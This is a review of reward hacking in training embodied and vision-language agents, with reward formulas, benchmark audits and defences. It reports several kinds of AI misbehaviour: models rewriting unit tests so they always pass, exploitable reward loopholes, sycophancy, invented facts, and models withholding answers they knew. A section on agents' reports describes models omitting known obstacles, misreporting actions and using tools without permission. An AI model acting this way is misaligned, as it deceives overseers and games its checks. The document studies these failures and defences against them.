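Liu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions with the description reward, then taught it to answer questions by imitating examples. Adding the reward training raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 0.5 to 3.8 points over imitation alone, depending on the examples. The reader's accuracy on one benchmark also rose from 42.5% to 44.3% when it used the trained model's descriptions, although they were shorter.

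The description training included questions from ChartQA and TextVQA, two of the benchmarks where performance improved most. These tasks were therefore not entirely new to the model, though the researchers interpret the largest gains as better visual skill on unfamiliar tasks. One model in the comparison also received an extra stage of training. Training a control model on the same extra questions, with a reward for the final answer, would separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of extra practice.

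Their test with damaged images gives some evidence that the model used what it saw. On ChartQA, the model with description training scored 59.0% on clean images, compared with 51.9% for the model without it. When noise covered part of each image, the scores fell to about 40% and 39%, so most of the improvement disappeared.

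## Agents that move, look and then answer

In embodied question answering, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building, moves around with a camera and then answers a question such as "Where is the mug?" The agent has to find the evidence for its answer, whereas a model that answers questions about a photograph receives the evidence with the question. The agent can fail by never reaching the evidence, or by reaching it and then answering from patterns learned in training instead of from what the camera shows.

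Das, Datta and colleagues introduced the task in *Embodied Question Answering* (2018). Their agent first learned to imitate the shortest path to the object it was asked about. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for answering correctly and for moving closer to the object. The second reward encouraged the agent to approach the object, but did not require its answer to depend on what it saw there. An agent asked about the colour of a car could walk to the car, guess a common colour and earn both rewards if the guess was right.

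Later that year, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues published *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, which tested a simple model that received only the question. The model did at least as well as the best published agents, except when the agents started very close to the object. As with the image benchmarks, patterns in the questions and answers let the model do well without seeing the environment.

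OpenEQA, a 2024 benchmark by Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, has more than 1,600 questions with free-form answers, so a model cannot pick from a list. A judge model compares each answer with a human's and gives it a mark from 1 to 5, which becomes a percentage:

score = 100% × (mark − 1) / 4

A mark of 3 is therefore worth 50%. The judge receives no images, so a lucky guess can still get full marks.

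### Right answers from an agent that got nowhere

Garg and colleagues designed their November 2026 audit to separate walking from answering. In each of its 200 episodes, set in 53 simulated houses, the agent has to reach a target object and then answer questions about other things along the way, such as whether a sink came into view before a houseplant. A program wrote the 800 multiple-choice questions from the simulator's log of the objects visible on a correct route. Random guessing would score 33.0%.

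The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered these questions with different evidence:

| Evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer options only, without the question | 39.0% |
| Question, options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Images from the agent's own attempt to reach the target | 45.5% |
| Images from a replay of the correct route | 57.4% |

The agent never reached a target. On average, it took 12 actions and moved 1.03 metres, while every target was at least 2.25 metres away. In 172 episodes, the test ended because the agent had not changed its position for eight steps. Turning to look around counted towards those eight steps, so the rule may have cut off some useful looking. The agent also chose each move from the current image alone, without a record of its earlier moves. The same model might have explored better in a different set-up.

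In one episode from a pilot run, the agent took eight actions, did not move and answered both questions correctly. The replay of the correct route took 30 actions, covered 10.75 metres and led to the same two answers. One question asked whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen, which most people could answer without seeing the kitchen.

The nearly equal scores of 45.4% and 45.5% might suggest that the model ignored its images, but the results for separate question types show otherwise:

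| Question | No images | Agent's own images | Correct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which room was an object in? | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Did an object appear? | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Did an object later leave view? | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| How many rooms did the robot enter? | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |

Answers given with the agent's images were much better on some questions and much worse on others, and these differences happened to cancel out. Part of the loss on rooms may come from the prompt, since only the version without images named the target's room. The questions are also about the correct route, which the agent did not follow. If it never left the hallway and truthfully reported seeing no kettle, its answer would be grounded in its own images but wrong.

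Flaws in the questions affect the replay score too. For a question about whether a bed was visible and later gone, the program could supply two frames that show the bed and none from afterwards. The low score of 39.6% on this type of question is therefore weak evidence of how well the model notices such changes.

Another flaw raises the replay score. When the question is how many rooms the robot entered, the number of supplied images equals the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases. Counting the images and ignoring their contents would therefore score 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. The model scored 68.1%, but its 8.6-point lead over image counting does not measure how much vision contributed, because the model may have combined several cues.

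Questions about the number of rooms account for about 5.1 of the 11.9 points between the score with the agent's own images and the score with the replay, and counting images could explain 3.9 of those. But raising the replay score for disappearing objects to the agent's 61.8% would widen the overall gap by 2.8 points. The replay also selects the frames for each question, which a real agent would have to do for itself. The 11.9 points are therefore a rough estimate of how much this model's score would gain from better evidence.

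Garg and colleagues tested a second agent, built on the specialised model MomaGraph-R1, which answers only after declaring that it has finished. It gave readable answers to 128 of the 800 questions, and 54 were right, which is 42.2% of the readable answers but only 6.8% of all the questions.

### When looking costs more than it earns

Garg and colleagues did not train their models on these scores, but the results indicate what a reward for the answer alone would encourage. If a correct answer earned 1 point, the agent that got stuck would average 0.455, and an agent with the replay's evidence would average 0.574, a gain of 0.119.

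Developers often penalize agents for each step to discourage wandering. With a hypothetical penalty of 0.01 per step, twelve extra steps would cancel the 0.12 gain from walking. The number of stored frames implies that the correct routes take about 41 actions each, 29 more than the stuck agent took, so following one would add 0.29 in penalties. Walking would be worthwhile only if the penalty were below about 0.004 per step.

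A developer can instead reward the search for evidence. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, did this for an agent that searches long videos instead of buildings. It can look up captions, objects and scenes, or request new frames from part of the video. The reward is

R = a × (1 + 0.3e − 0.2n) − 0.3c

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, e is the share of lookups that return something matching the correct option, n is 1 if the agent looked nothing up, and c is a penalty between 0 and 1 for long searches and invalid actions.

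Before penalties, a correct answer earns 0.8 without a lookup, 1.0 after a useless lookup and 1.3 if every lookup matches. An agent that already has a guess can therefore add 0.2 to its reward for a correct answer by making one pointless lookup. If the penalty for a turn is proportional to its share of the ten-turn limit, it is only 0.006 under the published weights. The evidence bonus also discourages checking, because a second lookup that finds nothing halves e. A careful search that ends in a wrong answer earns no bonus.

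Annotators checked 160 answers from the trained agent against the source videos. The agent was right on 69.4% of the questions, and on 67.5% it was right and had received enough evidence to support its answer, so unsupported correct answers were rare. The comparison agent was right on 61.9% and right with enough evidence on 59.4%. Because both agents trained with the same reward, these results do not establish that the lookup terms made unsupported correct answers rare.

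*Explore with Long-term Memory* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) adds together rewards for the agent's next action, its choice of where to explore, the answer and the format. It multiplies the first two by a coefficient that penalises contradictions between them, such as choosing to explore on the left and then turning right. The answer's reward is a separate term in the sum, so a lucky guess that is correct still earns that reward in full even if the agent made poor choices about where to go.

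### Agents that repeat impossible actions

Some agents receive clear evidence that an action failed and then try it again. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, measured this in August 2026 with household tasks in two simulators. When an agent attempted something impossible, such as grabbing an object out of reach, it received an error message with the advice to try a different action. The view did not change. These are the results in ALFWorld, the harder simulator:

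| Model | Failed actions it repeated at once | Tasks with a persistent loop | Tasks completed after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 71.8% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 18.4% | 42.5% | 25.7% |
| MiMo-Embodied, 7 billion | 63.3% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Embodied-R1.5, 8 billion | 52.1% | 92.5% | 5.3% |
| RoboBrain 2.0, 32 billion | 84.3% | 85.1% | 7.2% |

The last three models specialise in robotics, but they had to use unfamiliar commands, which may explain some of their failures. Counting exact repeats can also miss loops. In the other simulator, VirtualHome, Embodied-R1.5 repeated only 4.6% of its failed actions but got into a persistent loop in 58.0% of tasks, for example by turning back and forth.

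Albinhassan and colleagues avoided most of these failures without reinforcement learning. Their system explores first and records an object's location only after several views or a successful interaction confirm it. A planner then considers only actions that the recorded facts and a set of formal rules permit. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 1.5% to 90.3%. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the system had missed an object or recorded the wrong location for it during exploration. Someone must write down in advance what each action requires and changes, which is easier for a simulator than for a real kitchen.

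### Scoring each action

To discourage a repeated error without also discouraging the useful actions around it, *Replan for Error Recovery* (October 2026) scores each turn of a simulated robot arm instead of the whole rollout. Its 2-billion-parameter model can pick up an object, place it, return the arm to its home position or declare the task done. The reward for a turn is a weighted sum:

r = λ₁ × grounding + λ₂ × action + λ₃ × outcome

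The grounding term compares the boxes that the model draws around objects with the simulator's own boxes, and gives credit for covering the visible objects. The outcome term depends on the final progress, the number of steps and whether the agent stopped at the right time. Every turn in the rollout receives the same outcome reward. The action term adds a score for a valid command to a second score that depends on the command:

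| Command | Second part of the action reward |
|---|---|
| Pick or place | Change in (progress − penalty) |
| Home | Change in the number of visible objects |
| Done | 1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0 |

The penalty covers misplaced objects and grasps of irrelevant ones. Rewarding changes instead of levels stops the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly putting an apple in the tray and taking it out. If putting it in earns 0.2, taking it out loses 0.2.

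The reward for visibility lacks this protection. The pick and place rules do not penalise moving the arm in front of the camera, but returning it home earns a reward for clearing the view. A policy trained to maximise total reward over a rollout could therefore gain by repeatedly blocking and clearing the camera. The training method makes this unlikely, because the move that blocks the camera gets no credit for the later visibility reward. The method also compares home commands only with other home commands, so their rewards do not lead the policy to favour them over other actions.

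The paper tested the trained model on 1,503 starting points from new tasks and repeated the training without parts of the reward:

| Training | Task completed | No wrong grasp or placement | Completed without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0% | 53.1% | 10.6% |
| Full reward | 34.1% | 62.4% | 20.9% |
| No grounding term | 32.5% | 56.2% | 16.3% |
| No action term | 36.5% | 43.3% | 10.1% |
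| No penalty | 32.0% | 43.3% | 2.8% |
| No outcome term | 30.6% | 49.6% | 11.8% |

Without the penalty, the model completed far more tasks than before training, but the share it completed without errors fell from 10.6% to 2.8%. This is a clear case of reward hacking, and a comparison run shows that the missing penalty caused it. For example, if the task is to put the fruit in a tray, a policy can make progress by putting everything within reach in the tray. Dropping only the penalty did more harm than dropping the whole action term, probably because the remaining progress reward directly encouraged careless moves.

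The model without the action term completed slightly more tasks than the model with the full reward. A developer who measured only completion would have chosen it, although it made many more errors.

After training with ordinary GRPO, which computes one advantage per rollout, the model completed 13.9% of the tasks, fewer than before reinforcement learning. When GRPO computed a separate advantage for each turn, the model completed 31.8%, though only 8.9% without errors.

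Even per-turn rewards can reinforce a bad move, because each turn also gets credit for the outcome. The researchers therefore cap the advantage of any invalid or unhelpful pick or place at a small negative value. Without this cap and a matching minimum for helpful moves, the model corrected 52.9% of errors, down from 65.5%. But the cap also discourages preparatory moves that do not immediately improve the score.

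The result most relevant to grounding is how often the model restored the camera's view of the table when an arm blocked it. This rose from 40.7% of cases before reinforcement learning to 89.2% afterwards. On a real robot, the model moved the arm away after 0% of blocked views before training and 78.7% afterwards, although there were only ten trials per task.

The visibility reward does not seem to have caused most of this improvement. The model trained without the action term, and so without any reward for visibility, still restored the view in 87.4% of cases. A model trained with the full reward but without the error situations during reinforcement learning did so in 28.7%. The model apparently learned to look again because training included situations where it could not finish the task otherwise. Ye and colleagues found something similar with plots that a model could not interpret by guessing.

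### Rewards that fit the form of the answer

An agent in a building may have to give a location, a distance or a route instead of a sentence. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model for robots, uses a different reward for each kind of output. All of them range from 0 to 1:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Box | Overlap with the correct box |
| Point | 1 − distance from the correct point / 200, but at least 0 |
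| Path | 1 − 2 × distance between the two paths, but at least 0 |
| Number | 1 − 2 × relative error, but at least 0 |
| Order of events | Longest series of items in the correct order / length of the correct order |
| Direction | 1 if the answer includes a correct direction and no opposite one |
| Multiple choice or count | 1 for an exact match |
| Free text | 1 or 0 from a judge model with a reference answer |

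Partial credit helps a model learn to measure. An estimate within 10% of a room's true size scores 0.8, but would usually score zero under exact matching. Partial credit also raises the reward for guessing. Suppose rooms of 15, 20, 25 and 30 square metres are equally common. A model that always answers 20 would average 0.25 under exact matching and 0.57 under the partial-credit rule.

Two of the other formulas have loopholes. If left, right, forward and back are equally likely to be correct, guessing one direction earns 0.25 on average. Answering "left and forward" earns 0.5, because the rule accepts an extra direction unless it is the opposite of the correct one. When the task is to order three events, the answer "A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C" contains every possible order and would earn full reward unless the program that reads the answer rejects repeats. Both loopholes follow from the published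 formulas, and the report does not describe a model that exploited them.

The developers also tried to remove lucky answers from later training data. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, they sampled four answers with written reasoning for each question and kept only the correct ones. They used a critic model to filter out reasoning that took shortcuts or had no basis in the image. They also favoured questions on which the samples agreed, treating agreement as a sign that the answers were not lucky. Agreement is weak evidence of this, because a model that guesses the same way each time will also produce matching answers.

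The finished model averaged 65.6% on 38 tests, compared with 61.2% for the best model of similar size. The two models differ in their data and architecture as well as their rewards, so this comparison does not show how much the rewards contributed.

### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent that finishes a task usually tells its user what it did. This report is also a set of claims about evidence, in this case the record of the agent's own actions. A task-success reward may not depend on the report, so a robot that puts away nine of ten plates may get the same reward whether it says it left one out or says that everything went well.

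Software agents from OpenAI have shown this kind of omission. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". The card's overview, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the two new models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports this behavior in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. The models scored about the same as their predecessor on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's conduct can improve even as its reports get worse.

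Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a related problem in an earlier model, which was due for release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model misreported which actions it had taken to reach its goal and used outside tools and services without asking permission.

OpenAI has not established the cause of either problem. Reinforcement learning could produce such omissions if a scorer reads the final report and gives higher scores to reports that mention no problems. Suppose a report scores 0.6 if it mentions a missing file, 0.9 if it leaves this out, and 0 if the scorer detects the omission. Leaving out the missing file then scores higher on average whenever the scorer detects fewer than a third of omissions. But the models might also omit obstacles because they learned to write short summaries, or because they lost track of an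 early failure during a long task. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report many of these obstacles when instructed to, which is compatible with any of these explanations.

OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause in GPT-6.1 Astra and to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The judge assigning that reward would need to see the log of the agent's actions, because a judge that reads only the report could teach a model to sound candid without making its reports more accurate.

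## Defences that work with any kind of reward

A developer who cannot fix a reward can still change the training in other ways. Besides adding a KL penalty, they can stop the run early, combine several scorers, divide credit among the parts of an answer, or limit how the parameters can change. Most of these methods rely on some outside evidence of what a good answer is, and they fail against hacks that the evidence does not cover.

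### Stopping when a held-out score falls

In early stopping, developers regularly score the model on a measure that training does not optimise, and end the run when the score declines. The training step itself is unchanged. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after the score falls twice in a row and keeping the best earlier version of the model.

The rule was tested in a simulator, without training any real models. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest it kept rising, apart from noise. The rule stopped 99.3% of the runs whose score fell and only 1.5% of the others. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off stopped 38.3% of the runs whose score fell. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every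 30% saved less than 1%.

Real scores may level off without falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models and measured quality with two larger reward models. In one run, quality peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. If a flat score varies only by independent noise, any three successive checks have a one-in-six chance of showing two falls in a row, so the two-fall rule would eventually stop such a run, but at a random point.

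A comparison of the two scores detects a plateau better. Wang, Du and colleagues put both on a common scale and compute

capture index = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in proxy reward)

The index is 0 if the whole gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if quality has fallen. In the same run, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. For rubric rewards, the self-internalization gap can give a warning with less computation. None of these measures detects a hack that the held-out scorer also rewards.

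### Several scorers instead of one

An ensemble replaces the reward with the average, median or minimum of several scores. Each score can be written as true quality plus an error shared by all members and an error of its own. If the separate errors are independent and equally large, averaging n scores divides their variance by n but leaves the shared error unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error causes no disagreement between members, so a penalty for disagreement does not detect it.

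In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared single reward models with ensembles of five. They used each to pick the best of several summaries, then measured how often that summary beat one from the starting model. Summaries picked by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average. Those picked by ensembles won 87.3% of the time when the ensemble's members came from the same pretraining run, and 90% when each member came from a different run.

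Training with an ensemble of reward models still reinforced features that all its members favoured. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. When the reward was for summaries that the source supported, training with any single member or with the whole ensemble produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer figures to get wrong.

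Later work tried ensembles whose members came from different model families. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using its own verdicts as the reward and suppressing written reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then tested the answers with three judges from different families, counting an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. They accepted 44% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 55% of those it gave afterwards. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers given after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained directly on an ensemble's score and found a smoother reward curve, but the same late fall in accuracy.

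The number of judges therefore overstates the protection. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges from different providers. For n judges with an error correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six judges then count as about 1.9. Adding five open-weight judges, which were less accurate but made different errors, raised the number to 3.8.

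When judges share a doubt about one kind of question, using their majority vote as the reward can train a model to withhold answers it knows. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Their judges, set to a strict threshold, rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. With a majority vote of five judges as the reward, the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, although the vote had rejected only ten or eleven correct training answers of this kind.

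Changing how a judge works can help more than adding judges. When Zhou made a judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works only for questions the judge can usually solve itself.

### Random checks with a better scorer

If a good scorer is too expensive to use on every rollout, developers can use it on some. Wang, Du and colleagues audited each rollout with probability p. An audited rollout received the better scorer's reward, minus a fine if its proxy reward had been too high by comparison. They varied p but kept p times the size of the fine constant, and measured how often judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those from before reinforcement learning:

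| Defence | Preferred to earlier answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Audit 2% of rollouts, fine of 50 | 67.2% |
| Audit 20%, fine of 5 | 71.4% |
| Audit rollouts on which two reward models disagree, fine of 20 | 73.1% |
| Penalty on length | 60.4% |
| Minimum of two reward models from different families | 61.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, probably because a few heavily penalised rollouts dominate each update when penalties are rare and large. Audits that targeted disagreement gave the best result, but they covered 8.2% of rollouts instead of the planned 5%, and each one helped about as much as a random audit.

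The length penalty and the ensemble did worse than no defence. Neither addressed the traits that the reward models scored highly. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, towns and studies in 97–100% of tests. Policies trained on the other reward model left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look the answer up. An audit can correct such habits only if the better scorer detects them.

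### Credit for sentences and tokens

When every token in an answer gets the same advantage, a single wrong figure can make dozens of correct words less probable. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that in answers to financial questions, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were unsupported on average, but 94.7% of groups of eight answers contained at least one answer with an error.

Their method uses a language model to extract the factual claims and check them against the supplied documents. In each false claim it looks for the smallest wrong part, such as "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue. If an answer contains N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

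−1 for a wrong token, N⁻/N⁺ for a supported token, and 0 for any other token

If an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.05. These values sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from the false content to the true content without suppressing the whole answer. On three benchmarks with two models, the method beat the best competing training method on faithfulness to the documents by an average of 3.1 points.

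If an answer has no errors, all its advantages are zero. This removes a reason to pad it with safe claims, but a complete, correct answer is reinforced no more than one that states no facts. The method also inherits the checker's errors.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a single reward among sentences and then among tokens. The shares are never negative, so the method cannot penalise an invented sighting in a rewarded rollout.

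Scoring the steps of an argument creates new hacks. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward for mathematics that combines the share of correct steps, weighted 0.4, with a verdict on the whole solution, weighted 0.6. A failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30, and adding four trivial correct steps raises this to 0.35. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a baseline that favoured answers with fewer steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. In another case, the model replied only with phrases such as "Thank you." The proposed remedy was to add a check of the final answer.

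### Training one model to find exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to recognise exploits and use it to reduce the reward that exploits receive. The reward model stays fixed throughout.

1. A copy of the starting model, called the Hacker, learns to earn high reward. A small network, called the Auditor, takes the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is r + 0.5 log A, minus a KL penalty, so exploits that escape detection earn more.
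2. The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers by the Hacker. Suspicious answers score higher than the preferred answer, but their activations differ from those of a rejected answer in another direction than the preferred answer's do. The two models train in alternation, and the Auditor also revisits old exploits that it found hard to detect.
3. A new policy trains from the starting model with the reward r × A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. The Auditor no longer changes.

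In a test where genuine answers and exploits had almost equal rewards, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, the formula would reduce a reward of 0.9 to 0.71 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit. The formula assumes positive rewards, but ordinary preference training leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary. If a flagged answer had a reward of −1, the formula would raise it towards zero.

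Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of hack on three models. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
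| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model used the same discovered exploits, so the difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the gate itself helps. Auditing kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness, unlike the KL penalty and the ensemble.

Exploits transferred between tasks more readily than the defence did. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only to game programming tests rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the rate of test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on programs reduced it to 19.6%.

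The method needs a reward model's internal activations, so it cannot protect a string matcher or a judge available only through a company's interface. It also took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. If a reward model never receives the camera record, its activations give the Auditor little basis for telling a real sighting of the mug from an invented one.

### Restricting the direction of updates

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits parameter updates instead of changing the reward. A model's parameters form matrices. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a matrix into parts, each of which moves the layer's output along one direction, and ranks them by size.

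In a run without hacking, the largest direction at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the largest at step 80. In a run with hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower. This comparison cannot establish whether the turn caused the hacking or resulted from it, but it suggested a defence, *trusted-direction gradient alignment*:

1. Train the model briefly on clean supervised examples.
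2. Decompose the resulting change in each matrix and keep the K largest output directions u₁ … u_K, with sizes σ₁ … σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient G with

G′ = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

If K is 2 and the sizes are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient with components of 2 and 4 along the trusted directions and 5 elsewhere then has components of 1.5 and 1 along the trusted directions and 0 elsewhere.

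The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 24,379 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured the true reward on problems without it:

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
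| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization favours parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports that periodically updating the reference model in the KL penalty gave a higher true reward, although in theory this should have the same effect as weakening the penalty.

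The trusted directions delayed hacking but did not end it. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps. With one direction, the model avoided this for all 400 steps, but with five or ten it avoided it for only about 200. If the published batch size is the number of answers, two passes take about 190 steps, so the table ends just before hacking begins with five and ten directions.

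This was a preliminary study of one model and one loophole. Slower learning may explain part of the delay, because the projection discards much of each gradient, although the true reward reached a normal peak. Unlike auditing, the method works with any reward that gives a gradient for training, but it needs clean examples. If the mug is on the kitchen table in every example, a gradient that teaches the model to guess the table may lie in a trusted direction.

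### Hacking that retreats and returns

A fall in hacking during training does not mean the problem is over. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to write programs. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

For about the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the models' own programs failed. Between steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions with both models. A developer who stopped monitoring at step 20 would have missed the successful hack.

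Models seem to return to the exploit because they rarely earn reward honestly. The 4-billion-parameter model kept solving easier problems honestly, while the weaker model still relapsed on them. Capping the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update made both models relapse sooner. Monitoring should therefore continue as long as the exploit is available, especially on tasks the model seldom solves.

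Wu and Tang also penalised rollouts in which the model's internal states resembled those it has when processing sentences about taking shortcuts. In the larger model, this reduced test rewriting from 99.9% to 24.9%, while a penalty from a judge model reduced it to 31.6%. The best version multiplied the reward by 1 − 2σ(z) whenever the shortcut score z was above the group's average. σ(z) then exceeds one-half, which makes the factor negative, so even a correct solution receives a negative reward. The models retained their coding ability in their experiments, but the penalty is harsher than the discount Wu and Tang describe. They acknowledge that denying write access to the tests is generally simpler.

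### Reading five measures together

Suppose a developer trains the household agent with answer matching and gives no reward for abstaining. The developer tests three versions on the same 400 new questions. A held-out judge with the camera record gives 1 only if an answer is both right and supported. The numbers are invented:

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
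| Held-out judge score | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Average answer length | 18 words | 21 words | 39 words |
| Abstention rate | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Blind baseline | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Over the first 200 steps, the proxy reward and the judge score rise almost equally and the blind baseline barely moves, which shows that the agent has become better at finding things. Over the next 200 steps, the proxy reward rises by 0.08 and the blind baseline by 0.18, while the judge score stays level. The benefit of having the camera falls from 0.26 to 0.16, and the share of answers that are right but unsupported grows from 12% to 21%.

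Less frequent abstention helps explain the later rise in reward. The agent now answers another 8% of the questions, and at the blind success rate of 58% these answers would add about 0.05 of the 0.08 rise. The longer answers may contain invented sightings, and the developer can check for these by comparing some of the answers with the camera record.

No single row would be enough to diagnose the problem. A higher blind baseline is harmless if the judge score rises with it, and longer answers can be more informative. If abstention had risen instead, an unchanged judge score could mean that the agent had become too cautious.

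The two-fall rule would not have stopped this run, because the judge score fell only once. With 400 questions, a score near one-half has a standard error of about 0.025, so the fall of 0.01 could be noise, but the jump in the blind baseline is too large to be noise. The developer should keep the version from step 200 and continue training from there with questions whose answers are harder to guess.

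The developer should also split every row by kind of question. In Yue and Vance's experiments, overall accuracy and abstention rates looked normal while the models refused to answer most questions about the capitals of former states. An agent could likewise stop answering questions about bathrooms without changing any of the five averages much.
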